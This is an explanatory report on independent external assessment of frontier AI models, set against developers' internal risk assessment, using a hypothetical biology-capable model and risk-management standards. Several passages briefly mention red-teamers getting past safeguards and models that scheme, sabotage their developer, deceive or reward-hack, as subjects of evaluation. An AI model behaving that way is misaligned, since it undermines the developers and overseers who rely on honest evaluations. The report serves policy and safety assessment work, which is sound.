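# Independent External Assessment of Frontier AI Systems: What It Is For and How It Differs from Internal Risk Assessment

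## What are internal risk assessment and independent external assessment?

A frontier AI model is a general-purpose model at or near the highest level of capability reached so far. The company that trains the model is called its developer. The developer's internal risk assessment is its judgement of whether the model is safe enough to use and sell, together with the tests and reasoning behind that judgement. External assessment is any examination of the model or the developer's reasoning or working practices by people outside the company. An external assessor may also be independent, which means free of ties (money, employment, control over publication) that give the assessor a stake in the result. Many external assessors are only partly independent.

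External assessment often starts from internal assessment. *Facilitate Internal and Independent Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, points out that a developer's own assessment can be one of the main things outsiders analyse, to the extent that the developer makes it available.

### How a developer assesses its own model

Developers publish their procedure in a safety framework, a policy that states which dangerous capabilities call for which safeguards. A capability threshold is the level of capability at which the framework requires more safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of frontier developers, describes the typical framework as having two stages. First, a team inside the company tests whether the model crosses a threshold. If it does, the developer then adds safeguards and judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. A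 hypothetical model called Heron, which is unusually good at laboratory biology, illustrates how much discretion this leaves the developer.

The team first works out who might misuse Heron, to do what, and what stops that person today. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests frontier models itself, calls this risk modelling. In *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, AISI argues that without it nobody can turn test results into an assessment of risk. Heron's developer worries most about someone with a biology degree who can find published protocols but cannot make them work in the lab. The team therefore needs to measure how well Heron can help with laboratory troubleshooting, which a quiz on textbook microbiology would not test.

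Heron's developer then runs capability tests. Suppose the framework sets its biology threshold at "substantial assistance" with making a weapon. Tests produce scores, so someone has to decide beforehand which score counts as "substantial". The developer chooses the average score of specialist virologists on a set of open-ended troubleshooting questions. The specialists average 50 per cent and Heron scores 46 per cent.

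That result may fall below the threshold only because the testers didn't try hard enough. Better prompts, extra training on the task, access to software tools and ways round the model's refusals can all raise a score. Evaluators call this work elicitation. Writing about its first year of testing, AISI admitted that it was still far from being able to claim it could get as much out of a model as a determined user could. Heron's developer could next run an uplift study, which compares people who have the model's help with people who have only existing tools such as internet search. But uplift studies are slow and the launch date is close, so the developer decides to treat the threshold as crossed.

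The developer now adds safeguards. It trains Heron to refuse certain requests, sets up a classifier (a second, smaller model that screens for dangerous content), and tightens security around the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because refusals and classifiers don't help once someone has stolen a copy. Testers then try to get around these safeguards. Suppose 3 of their 200 attempts yield real help. Testing alone can't determine whether that rate is acceptable, because the answer depends on who will have access to Heron and what else those people could use. Managers consider the result and decide whether to release Heron, restrict it to vetted customers, improve the safeguards and test again, or postpone the release.

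Finally, the developer writes a system card, which accompanies the released model and reports its tests and safety judgements. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* notes that details about how developers reached their results can be scant. Heron's card might report the score of 46 and the decision to add safeguards as a precaution. A reader would still want to know how many days the testers spent on elicitation and who chose 50 per cent as the threshold.

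A developer may also use Heron inside the company well before any customer does. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) point out in *Frontier AI Auditing* that even a model that never reaches an outside user can cause harm. An assessment that covers only the launch would miss harm from internal use.

### Outside the company, and independent of it

The case for outside assessment is, in short, that everyone who made a decision about Heron works for the company that wants to sell it. Brundage and colleagues distinguish several terms for what outsiders do. An assessment is any effort to determine the properties of an AI system or its developer. An evaluation measures or analyses something, such as how Heron performs on a new set of troubleshooting questions. Verification confirms a specific claim, for example that the model the team tested is the model the company released, though risk management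 standards use the word in other senses. An audit systematically checks claims or practices against stated criteria and ends in a conclusion that other people can rely on. For example, an auditor might check whether Heron's developer followed its own framework and sign the conclusion.

None of these definitions settles how free the outsider is. Location and independence vary separately, which gives four combinations.

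| | Not independent | Independent |
|---|---|---|
| **Inside the developer** | The development team tests its own model | An internal audit function reports to the board (independent of the teams it audits, though not of the company) |
| **Outside the developer** | A contracted red team tests the model, and the developer controls its report | An assessor chooses its own questions and publishes what it finds |

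The development team knows Heron best, but its members also have the most to lose from a bad result. An internal auditor is paid by the same company but reports to the board of directors, so the head of the Heron project cannot order a finding changed. The contracted red team (people who attack a system to find its weaknesses) has its own offices and payroll, but if its contract lets the developer choose the targets and keep the report private, the public learns only what the developer is willing to share. An assessor free of the developer's control can investigate questions the developer would rather avoid and publish the findings.

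A contracted red team can still be useful. The Frontier Model Forum lists "supplementation" among the purposes of bringing in outsiders, in which specialists design tests for the developer's internal use in fields where its own staff know too little. A biosecurity expert who writes Heron's troubleshooting questions on those terms probably improves the internal assessment, but her work remains part of it.

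Assessors in the upper right cell are "independent" only of other people in the same organization. *Conformity assessment* (2020), the International Organization for Standardization's (ISO) general vocabulary for testing and certification, defines independence as freedom "from the control or authority of another person or organization". Independence is therefore always relative to a particular person or organization. ISO defines impartiality separately, as objectivity about the outcome. An assessor could be outside the developer's control and still be biased, for instance because a rival of the developer pays them.

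### First, second and third party

Discussions of AI assessment often use older labels, which ISO defines by the assessor's relation to the thing being assessed. A first-party assessor is the organisation that provides the thing. A second-party assessor has a user's interest in it, as a hospital would if it tested Heron before buying access. A third-party assessor is independent of the provider and has no user interest in the thing.

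ISO says in a note that an activity is still first-party when an outside body performs it on the provider's behalf and under the provider's control, and gives the example of an internal audit by a hired consultant. On that reading, Heron's contracted red team is a first party.

Writers on AI use the terms "second-party" and "third-party" more loosely. In comments that NTIA quoted, the advocacy groups Accountable Tech, AI Now and EPIC classed work by contracted vendors as "second-party" auditing. The Frontier Model Forum calls all outside work third-party, including the supplementary kind. Government bodies are also hard to classify. AISI treats its own work as third-party evaluation, while ISO gives regulators that enforce consumer protection law as an example of a second party, since they represent the interests of users. AISI is not such a regulator, but it works for a government that has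 an interest in how these systems behave. When a system card mentions "third-party testing", then, a reader can safely infer little more than that the testers were not the developer's employees.

### Internal audit

Internal audit is the strongest check a company can put on itself, and banks, listed companies and public bodies routinely have it. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how it would work at an AI developer. A chief audit executive would plan reviews, typically for the next twelve months, based on where the risks are greatest. The board would approve the plan and receive the findings directly. Professional standards give internal auditors unrestricted access to records, systems and staff, although Gomez and colleagues expect developers to need limits around the most sensitive material, such as model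 weights.

The audits would cover three layers. At the model layer, auditors would ask whether the tests measure what they are meant to measure and whether the classifiers withstand attacks. For Heron, they would closely examine the troubleshooting questions. This layer provides the most direct evidence about dangerous capabilities, but that evidence takes the most resources to gather and becomes outdated fastest, because new ways of attacking a model keep appearing.

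An audit of the surrounding systems checks whether the logs capture suspicious use, whether alerts reach someone who can act on them, and who can copy the weights. These findings stay valid longer, but they do not show how often attacks on the model succeed.

Governance audits examine who approved a release, what they had read when they approved it, and whether the company followed its own framework. These audits are cheap because they rely mostly on interviews and documents, but they can be badly wrong when nobody examines the technical systems. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit agency Equifax, which had risk registers and incident policies on paper in 2017 but left known vulnerabilities unpatched until attackers exploited them.

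Timing is also a difficulty, because the professional norm is to review high-risk areas annually, but major frontier models appear roughly every 110 days, according to an estimate cited by Gomez and colleagues. They therefore suggest more frequent audits where risks change fastest, automated monitoring of some controls, and unscheduled reviews lasting six to eight weeks when something unexpected happens.

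A company can outsource its entire internal audit function, or it can employ the chief audit executive and bring in outside specialists, which Gomez and colleagues find the most flexible arrangement. Monzo, a British bank, went from a fully outsourced function in 2018 to a largely in-house one by 2024. Outsourcing provides experience and some credibility, but it does not by itself turn internal audit into third-party assessment, as ISO's example of the consultant shows.

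Gomez and colleagues present internal audit as a complement to external evaluation, and they concede that outsiders may see a purely in-house team as "marking one's own homework". There are several reasons not to rely on internal audit alone. The findings go to the board of a company that gains from releasing the model, and the public may never see them. AI safety expertise is scarce, so the auditors may come from the teams that designed the controls, unless the company enforces a cooling-off period. The company can also rewrite the audit function's mandate or cut its budget. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, combined an internal review of its analysis of sabotage risk (the risk that its models might work against the company) with an outside review by METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models.

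The proposal is still mostly a design. It draws on auditing standards and experience in other industries, and it reports little evidence that assurance at frontier developers yet extended to governance and controls across the whole company. Internal audit could plausibly offer continuity and access to material that a developer would hesitate to show an outsider. An external assessor who can read a competent internal audit report starts out much better informed than one who has only the system card.

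### Who the outside assessors are

Government testing of frontier models took shape in 2023 and 2024. AISI, called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, began building its team in November 2023. Over roughly its first year, it reported results on four large language models from major companies, ran several pre-release tests and started joint testing with its US counterpart. In March 2024, NTIA supported a mix of internal and independent evaluations. AISI said the science was too young to certify any system as safe. These early tests were also narrow by later standards. According to *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a paper from the AI policy research organisation GovAI, outside evaluators have mostly tested models through external interfaces before deployment, without a view of the company behind them. They often saw only the final version, shortly before the public did, according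 to Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026).

The field remains small. Andrew Freedman, head of the non-profit Fathom, told NPR in September 2026 that it had about a few dozen organisations worldwide. They differ in purpose and in who pays them.

AISI is the leading example of a government assessor. Its stated mission is to give governments an empirical understanding of how safe frontier systems are, and it can draw on national security knowledge that no private body has. It tests whether systems can be misused in chemistry, biology and hacking, how they affect individuals and society, whether they can act without human oversight, and how strong their safeguards are.

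METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a non-profit. It says in one of its reports that it takes no payment from AI companies, except that it uses their products without paying the full computing cost, and that this and its work with unreleased models give it a reason to stay on good terms with them. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developer in pursuit of goals that nobody intended. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes organising outside assessment around a developer's safety claims, which the assessor tries to verify or disprove.

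Commercial testers range from specialist security companies such as Irregular, which assesses how well models can carry out cyberattacks, to large consultancies. In September 2026 Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture to place evaluators inside Anthropic. Accenture also has a separate business relationship with Anthropic to promote the use of Anthropic's AI tools, and readers would not learn of such a tie from the label "external".

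Academics make up the last group. Anka Reuel, a doctoral candidate at Stanford University who studies AI evaluation, told NPR that academics and civil society groups can act as evaluators without belonging to an evaluation organisation. Outsiders who have no agreement with a developer can use only the product available to any customer. Brundage and colleagues found that most evaluators still had only this access at the end of 2025.

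In the newest arrangement, an outsider called an embedded assessor works within the developer for weeks or months. On 16 November 2026 OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, announced such agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other AI research organisations, Transluce and Goodfire. All four are outside OpenAI, but their independence from it was disputed within a day. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objected that in many cases OpenAI approves the members of the assessors' teams and chooses which of its staff they may interview. The article discloses that the magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI. OpenAI replied, in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet and that assessors can ask to speak to other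 employees.

The answer seems to differ between assessors. Apollo's terms, quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, provide for two public reports. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo may explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it some other way. Apollo is therefore free to reach an unfavourable conclusion, but OpenAI keeps some control over which evidence it can publish. *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter from the AI Evaluator Forum with more than a hundred signatories, had asked in September for evaluators with full editorial control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that Goodfire will help debug models during training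 and publish what it discovers, but that the "primary audience" for its work is OpenAI's own researchers. Much of Goodfire's role is closer to supplementing OpenAI's internal work than to checking it.

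## What do risk management standards say about independent review?

International standards on risk management allow for independent review of a risk assessment but do not require it, and an organisation can follow them using a reviewer from its own staff. The closest they come to a general rule is one sentence in IEC 31010, a guide to techniques for assessing risk. Standards on inspection and certification give more detail on who may do the checking.

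### IEC 31010 and ISO 31000

The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which sets standards for electrical and electronic technology, prepared IEC 31010 with ISO. People often call it ISO/IEC 31010 because the second edition, IEC's *Risk management* (2019), carries both organisations' logos. It summarises some forty techniques. One of them, fault tree analysis, starts from an unwanted event and works back to its possible causes. For Heron, the hypothetical model with unusual skill at laboratory biology, the event might be an amateur producing a dangerous pathogen, and the branches would include a classifier that fails and a stolen copy of the weights.

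The techniques support ISO 31000, the general standard on managing risk. An organisation that follows the standard first sets out the context of its decision and its criteria for judging risks. It then carries out risk assessment, which consists of identifying the risks, analysing them and comparing them with the criteria. The next step is risk treatment, which means changing the risk, for instance by adding safeguards. The organisation monitors, consults and keeps records throughout.

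A developer's safety framework fits this pattern fairly well, with the capability threshold as a risk criterion and the safeguards as treatment. But a single threshold is a crude criterion. Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2011), which adopts the 2009 edition of IEC 31010 unchanged, describes one dividing line between risks that need treatment and risks that don't as the simplest option. Such a line gives "attractively simple results" but doesn't account for uncertainty about the size of the risk or about where the line belongs. Heron's developer has this problem with a score of 46 per cent and a threshold of 50. A common alternative uses three bands: intolerable risks, negligible risks, and a middle band where decision-makers weigh costs against benefits.

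These documents have limits as a guide to frontier AI. IEC warns that conventional techniques "might not be useful or meaningful" for very novel issues with high uncertainty and little experience to draw on, or for questions on which stakeholders strongly disagree. In such cases, it advises combining several techniques to gain a partial understanding, then making judgements in light of organisational and societal values. The biological risk from a frontier model probably meets both descriptions. IEC 31010 is therefore more useful as a source of questions to ask about an assessment than as a procedure for determining whether Heron is safe.

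### What clause 6.4.1 recommends

Malaysia also adopted the 2019 edition unchanged, and Standards Malaysia's *Risk management* (2021) contains the published wording of clause 6.4.1, which recommends verifying and validating results "where practicable". Verification means checking that the analysts did the analysis correctly, and validation means checking that it was the right analysis for their objectives. A team could calculate Heron's average score correctly, and so pass verification, but fail validation because the questions have little to do with making a weapon.

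IEC lists four checks under validation:

- whether the scope of the analysis suits its stated goals
- whether all the critical assumptions are credible, given the information available
- whether the analysts used appropriate methods, models and data
- whether the conclusions survive other methods, approximations and sensitivity analysis (changing individual inputs to see how far the result moves)

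The list under verification has five entries, but they overlap. Without the repetition, four checks remain:

- whether the mathematics and calculations are valid
- whether the results stay the same when someone presents the data differently
- which inputs have a significant effect on the results
- whether the results agree with past experience, or with what happens afterwards

The border between the two lists is loose, since sensitivity to inputs appears in both.

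The IEC standard has one sentence on independent review: "For some situations verification and validation can involve independent review processes." The wording barely changed from a 2017 committee draft. ISO and IEC draft their standards under shared rules that give verbs such as "can" fixed meanings. ISO explains in another standard that "shall" marks a requirement, "should" a recommendation, "may" a permission and "can" a possibility. IEC therefore recommends verification and validation, but mentions independent review only as a form they can take. The clause does not identify the situations that call for independent review or define "independent".

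The clause also doesn't require the reviewer to come from outside the organisation. Since ISO treats independence as relative, a biosecurity team that works for Heron's developer but doesn't answer to the head of the Heron project could plausibly count as an independent reviewer. A developer could also skip independent review and still be following the guidance. So when a company announces that it uses IEC 31010, the public can't tell from this whether an outsider has seen the analysis.

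IEC is firmer about consulting people than about having them check the work. An organisation *should* identify stakeholders and others with useful knowledge, and consider their perspectives, whether or not they take part in the assessment. IEC says one benefit is their input on whether a risk is acceptable, particularly when it would affect them. A model that might help someone start an epidemic could affect almost anyone. But people can give their views on a risk without seeing the data behind the company's estimate. IEC also warns that cognitive and cultural biases can distort estimates of likelihood, but it does not recommend that somebody else check those estimates.

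Clause 6.6, on records, may help outside review more than the sentence that mentions such review. Under this clause, an organisation should document its results, its methods and the reasons for its assumptions in enough technical depth for a reader to review and validate both the process and the outcome. Standards Malaysia lists "enable verification of the assessment" and "provide an audit trail" among the purposes of these records. A system card as sparse as Heron's would fall well short of this standard, though the developer's internal files may be fuller. The organisation decides what to communicate and to whom, so good records can exist without any outsider reading them.

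### What changed after 2009

The main clauses of the 2009 edition do not call for independent review. Under these clauses, organisations should regularly monitor and review their risks to verify that assumptions still hold, results match experience and staff are applying the techniques properly. They should make someone accountable for these reviews, and that person can be anybody. The clause on documentation covers limitations, assumptions, and the sources and validation of data. In Standards Malaysia's text of this edition, the table of techniques says that the Delphi technique, a structured way of pooling expert opinion, involves "independent analysis and voting by experts". Here, "independent" describes how the experts work and does not restrict their ties to the organisation.

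The scope clause of the 2009 edition also rules out using the document for certification, regulation or contracts. The 2019 scope clause omits that sentence. The newer edition is still guidance, but its introduction recommends formal, standardised techniques to organisations that must assess risks for compliance purposes. IEC lists more detail on verifying and validating among the main changes. The guidance therefore moved towards more checking between the two editions, and independent review entered the main text as an option.

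### The checks applied to one claim

Suppose Heron's developer publishes the claim that "this model gives novices no significant help with biological weapons". The developer relies on the two test results already described. With safeguards off, Heron scored 46 per cent on the troubleshooting questions, compared with the virologists' 50 per cent, and with safeguards on, it gave real help in 3 of 200 attempts.

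The claim needs to be more specific before anyone can check it. IEC says that the size of a risk depends on whether the controls work, and advises analysts always to state what they assume about those controls. "No significant help" could apply to Heron with or without its safeguards. The developer had already decided to treat its biology threshold as crossed when the safeguards were off, so the claim can only apply to Heron with safeguards on.

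IEC does not assign the checks to anyone. The table gives judgements about who is *able* to do each one, not about whether an insider would report a damaging result.

| Check | Question about Heron | Can an insider do it as well as an outsider? |
|---|---|---|
| Validation: scope | Do the tests cover novices, and each stage at which they would need help? | Less well |
| Validation: assumptions | Will the classifier hold up, and will the weights stay secure? | In part |
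| Validation: methods and data | Is success per attempt the right measure? Did the test questions appear in the training data? | Yes, and better on the training data |
| Validation: other methods | Would a different kind of study reach the same conclusion? | Less well |
| Verification: calculations | Are the averages and margins of error right? | Yes |
| Verification: presentation | Would other wording leave a different impression? | Yes |
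| Verification: inputs | Which choices move the result most? | Yes, and often better |
| Verification: experience | Do incidents and later use agree with the claim? | In part |

The scope of the tests looks doubtful. The claim is about novices, but the troubleshooting questions measured Heron's knowledge, and nobody watched a novice try to use its answers. Troubleshooting is also only one part of making a weapon. An insider could notice both gaps, but the people who designed the tests have already decided that they covered enough, and an outsider isn't committed to that decision.

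Judging the assumptions takes knowledge that no single party has. The developer's security staff know best how hard it would be to steal the weights. Biosecurity specialists are best placed to judge whether a novice could hire someone with the skills that Heron refuses to teach, and some of them work for governments and hold information they can't share with a company.

Three successes in 200 attempts is a rate of 1.5 per cent, but a user who fails can try again. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, someone who made 50 attempts would have a probability of about 53 per cent of getting through at least once. The rate per attempt is therefore the wrong measure for a persistent attacker, and an insider who knows some statistics can see that as easily as an outsider. An insider can also search Heron's training data for copies of the test questions, which would have inflated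 its score. Outsiders can do this only if the developer lets them.

Other methods might include an uplift study with real novices or a second set of questions written by different specialists, and the developer could arrange either. But a second analysis by the same team may repeat the faults of the first, because the team has the same attacker in mind and the same idea of a good answer. This is probably the check where an outsider adds most.

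The calculations are routine by comparison, and anyone with the raw results can do them. If there were 100 troubleshooting questions, chance alone would typically move Heron's score by about 5 points, so the 4-point gap between Heron and the virologists is weak evidence of a real difference. Three successes in 200 are compatible with a true rate of around 4 per cent.

Finding another way to present a result takes a little more imagination, but an insider who wants to can do it. For example, "below expert level" and "92 per cent of expert performance" describe the same score. If a few outstanding virologists pulled the average up, Heron may have scored higher than most of the group.

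The choice of threshold matters a great deal, since Heron would have crossed a threshold of 45 per cent. Elicitation effort matters too, because another fortnight of it might have pushed the score past 50. The developer's own staff can rerun the test under both conditions without asking anyone outside for permission. An outsider would need access to the model with its safeguards off and good records of the original test.

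Past experience offers little reassurance about rare catastrophes. Standards Malaysia's text of the 2009 edition cautions against assuming that an event will not happen because it never has. That caution would apply to a biological attack carried out with an AI model's help, even if there had never been one. Experience after a model's release is more informative. The developer can see from its logs what people attempt on its service, while a government may learn of a plot that left no trace there.

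Outside reviewers have the clearer advantage in validation, mainly in choosing what to test and how. A reviewer who only rechecks the developer's arithmetic does work that a careful insider could do.

### When "verified" means something else

"Verified" has more than one meaning, so it is worth asking which applies when an outsider is said to have verified a safety assessment. ISO/IEC 17029, published in 2019, sets requirements for bodies that validate and verify claims in any industry. ISO explains that, unlike other standards for assessment bodies, it requires the thing under examination to be a claim. Software engineers use the term in their own way, as in *Independent verification & validation (IV&V)* from CWDS, a California state office for child welfare technology.

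| | What someone checks | Validation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| IEC 31010 | A risk analysis | It was the right analysis for the purpose | The analysts did it correctly |
| ISO/IEC 17029 | A claim | A claim about the future is plausible | A claim about the past is true |
| CWDS | Software or hardware | The system correctly does what the requirements demand | The requirements are correctly defined |

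CWDS nearly reverses IEC's terms, because it uses "verify" for checking that the builders set out to make the right thing. ISO/IEC 42119-3, a draft on testing AI systems, uses the same terms for checks on the system itself, against its specifications and its users' needs. It includes formal verification, which is mathematical proof that a system has a certain property. A reader who took "verified" to mean proved in this way would greatly overestimate what an outside reviewer of Heron had established.

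Under ISO/IEC 17029, a body could verify the claim that Heron scored 46 per cent, because the test has already happened. The claim that Heron will give novices no significant help is about the future, so the body could at most confirm that it is plausible. The same limit applies to the most important safety claims, because they are about what people will manage to do with a model after its release.

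A body that works under ISO/IEC 17029 also needs a programme, which is a set of rules for the particular field that covers the procedure and the competence of the people who carry it out. The programme can also set a level of assurance, such as "reasonable" or "limited". Programmes range from legal frameworks to agreements between the body and its client. If the programme were an agreement with Heron's developer, the developer would have a say in the rules of its own examination. Current uses of the standard include reports on greenhouse gas emissions and the environmental footprints of products, and ISO lists artificial intelligence as a potential new use. The standard also has a clause on facts discovered after the body has issued its statement. This clause would probably apply often to AI, since somebody may find a new way around Heron's classifier a week after the statement appears.

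Here too, the body does not have to be external. It may be a first, second or third party, and ISO makes impartiality a principle for all three.

### Degrees of independence for inspectors

The 2012 edition of ISO/IEC 17020, the standard for inspection bodies, describes three types of body with different degrees of independence. A Type A body provides third-party inspection and must be independent of everyone with a stake in the items it inspects, including their designers, manufacturers, suppliers, owners and users. A Type B body is a separate, identifiable unit inside an organisation that makes or uses the items, and it inspects only for that organisation. A Type C body is also part of such an organisation, but it need not be a separate unit and may also inspect for other clients.

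These grades apply fairly easily to AI. A separately managed testing department at Heron's developer would resemble type B. A red team lent by a rival developer to test Heron would resemble type C, since its employer makes similar products. An institute with no commercial interest in any model would come closest to type A. All three may inspect competently, and customers can use the grade to judge which interests to keep in mind when reading the report.

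### Why a certified management system does not show that a model is safe

ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, sets requirements for an AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments and reviews through which an organisation governs its work with AI. Because these are requirements, a certification body can audit a company against them and issue a certificate. The company must also run internal audits with objective and impartial auditors, but these can be its own employees. ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for the certification bodies, including the competence of their auditors.

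The certificate covers how the company manages its work. An auditor at Heron's developer would check whether the company has a process for assessing AI risks, follows it and keeps records. The company sets its own risk criteria as part of that process. If it chose 50 per cent as its biology threshold, explained the choice and applied it consistently, the auditor could find everything in order without asking Heron any questions, even if the threshold was far too lenient.

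ISO also separates management system certification from product certification in other industries. ISO/IEC 17029 notes that an audit of a producer's management system can be an input to product certification, so the audit alone does not certify the product. Another problem is that a certificate attests conformity for a defined period, and developers replace frontier models so quickly that it could easily outlast the model on sale at the time of the audit.

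A management system audit can still show outsiders things they would struggle to learn from testing a model, such as whether a named person is responsible for acting on a bad result and whether the company has a procedure for delaying a release. To certify Heron itself, an outside body would need agreed criteria for what the model must not be able to do and reliable tests of whether it meets them.

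## Why is a developer's own assessment not enough?

A developer could follow every standard described so far and have only its own staff check the result. The case for outside assessment therefore has to rest on what goes wrong when a company judges its own model. *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs* (Anderljung, Smith and colleagues, 2023) made an early version of that case. (LLMs are large language models, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude.) The paper treated AI governance as partly a problem of information. It argued that users, campaigners and lawmakers all make decisions about these models and shouldn't have to rely only on what developers tell them. Outsiders could help by verifying developers' claims and finding problems that developers had missed.

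The case for external assessment rests on four arguments that are easy to confuse. The developer benefits from a favourable result. Members of its team may all overlook the same thing. People outside the company can't see the evidence, so few of them believe even a true claim of safety. The company may also lack expertise or secret information that the assessment needs. Each argument is a reason to involve a different kind of outsider, though a company could fix some of these problems without one.

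### Conflict of interest

Heron's developer earns nothing from selling Heron until it releases the model. That incentive can affect the assessment even if nobody lies. The developer's staff choose the threshold, how many days to spend on elicitation, and whether a half-useful answer counts as real help. Each choice could reasonably go either way, but if most of them lean slightly towards release, the final judgement can be badly wrong. Brundage and colleagues also describe more direct pressure on safety teams to narrow the scope of their work or sign off early to keep a launch on schedule.

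Other industries provide precedents. Anderljung and colleagues cite tobacco companies, which concealed evidence of harm for about fifty years, and add that a company may also prefer not to look for problems. Brundage and colleagues cite the 737 MAX airliner, for which Boeing did too much of its own certification while commercial pressure overrode safety concerns. In AI, ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, alleging that the company's internal culture puts growth and rapid development before safety.

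These precedents show that commercial interest can corrupt self-assessment, but not how often it does, because people remember the cases that ended badly. A developer also has selfish reasons to be careful, since a disaster would bring lawsuits and drive customers away. But most of the harm from an epidemic would fall on people unconnected to the company, so the developer's own losses give it too little reason for caution.

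An outside assessor solves this problem only if it does equally well whether the result is good or bad. Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues point out in *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?* that an evaluation company that needs repeat business from developers also has a reason to produce favourable results. They favour a larger role for publicly accountable government bodies where both developers and private evaluators have such incentives.

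A better internal process can reduce the conflict of interest. Heron's developer could commit to its thresholds before testing starts and not tie the safety team's bonuses to launch dates. But as with internal audit, a company that profits from the release still makes the final decision.

### Shared blind spots

Even a developer with no commercial interest could miss things. Heron's team has been picturing a biology graduate who asks for help with a failed experiment, and perhaps nobody has thought about a patient user who splits one dangerous question into many harmless-looking ones. Brundage and colleagues cite research on groupthink, in which members of a close team keep their doubts to themselves and explain warnings away together. Anderljung and colleagues add that a model can behave in so many ways that even an earnest developer is unlikely to find all its important flaws.

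Developers largely accept this argument. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and VentureBeat quotes Anthropic's remark that no single research team can explore every productive idea for an evaluation. Neither company was a neutral judge, since each had an obvious interest in how its rival's models performed. Each could still find flaws the other had missed, because that depends on the outsider thinking differently rather than being neutral.

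An outsider can also look for gaps in the developer's tests without running new ones. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's internal alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developer intends. Transluce will examine how well those evaluations capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended).

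A company may be able to do more about this defect on its own than about the other three. It could set up a second team with a different background, without showing it the first team's tests. The Frontier Model Forum accepts internal assessors for open-ended testing if they are sufficiently independent of the teams that ran the original assessment. The weakness is that both teams probably learned the same methods from the same colleagues. An outside assessor who relies on the same public tests as the developer has that weakness too.

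### How much a second test adds

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows how much shared blind spots matter. All the numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model has a 10 per cent chance of being unsafe before anyone tests it. The internal test passes 98 per cent of safe models and 50 per cent of unsafe ones. To get the chance that a model is unsafe even though it passed, divide the share of models that are unsafe and pass by the share that pass:

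(0.10 × 0.50) ÷ (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.98) = 0.050 ÷ 0.932 ≈ 5.4 per cent

An outside assessor then applies a different test, which passes 95 per cent of safe models and 20 per cent of unsafe ones. Its errors are separate from those of the internal test, which means that an unsafe model has the same 20 per cent chance of slipping through whether or not the internal test caught it, and likewise for the false alarms on safe models. The calculation now starts from 5.4 per cent instead of 10, and a second pass lowers the chance to 1.2 per cent. It may be easier to follow with 1,000 models:

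| Models that remain | Safe | Unsafe | Chance that a remaining model is unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any test | 900 | 100 | 10% |
| After passing the internal test | 882 | 50 | 5.4% |
| After also passing an outside test with separate errors | 838 | 10 | 1.2% |
| After also passing an outside repeat of the internal test | 882 | 50 | 5.4% |

In the last row, the outsiders repeat the internal test and get the same answer for every model. The same 50 unsafe models pass again, and the chance stays at 5.4 per cent because the repeat adds no new information about the models. Separate methods therefore matter as well as separate people.

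The errors of most real tests would partly overlap. Suppose the outside test still misses 20 of the 100 unsafe models, but the internal test also missed all 20. Then 20 unsafe models pass both tests, and the chance that a model passing both is unsafe is 2.3 per cent, about twice what it would be if the errors were independent.

Repeating a test is more useful in practice than the table shows, because testers make mistakes. The Frontier Model Forum says that replication often reveals errors in how the original team ran a test, or shows that small changes in wording change the score. But repeating a test doesn't help if it measures the wrong thing.

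The formula doesn't depend on who employs the testers. If Heron's developer ran the second test itself, with the same error rates, and reported the result honestly, the chance would fall to the same 1.2 per cent. The outside test catches 40 unsafe models that the internal test missed, but it also fails 44 safe ones, and each of those failures means a delay or more testing.

### Credibility

The example assumes that everyone knows how good the tests are, but a hospital deciding whether to buy access to Heron doesn't. If its managers suspect that the internal test passes 80 per cent of unsafe models rather than 50, a pass lowers their estimate of the chance that Heron is unsafe from 10 per cent to only 8.3. If they think the company would have announced a pass whatever happened, they learn nothing from the announcement and their estimate stays at 10 per cent. The developer may therefore be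 unable to convince them that the chance is 5.4 per cent, even if its test is good enough to justify that figure.

Careful developers lose the most when outsiders can't verify safety claims. Brundage and colleagues describe a market in which a responsible company pays for thorough safety work, a less cautious one makes the same claims more cheaply, and customers can't tell the two apart. Insurers have a similar difficulty, and some have started to exclude harm from AI altogether.

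A developer can't solve this problem by publishing all its evidence, because some of it is dangerous. The 3 attacks that got past Heron's safeguards are the best evidence of where those safeguards are weak, and anyone who read a full description could try them. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives as one reason for letting outsiders in that the company can't publish everything relevant to its safety work. Some of it would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Evaluators therefore examine the material and publish their conclusions with what evidence they can share. In October 2026, Anthropic began giving a METR team access similar to an employee's on these terms.

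To fix this defect, an outside assessor has to see the confidential evidence, be free to publish an unfavourable conclusion, and have the trust of the people who will read it. Different readers may trust different assessors. For example, a British minister might accept AISI's assessment of Heron, while a foreign government might want its own experts to assess it. Improving the developer's internal process does little to fix the defect, because outsiders can't see that process either. The developer can help slightly by publishing its thresholds before it tests, so that anyone can check later whether it changed them.

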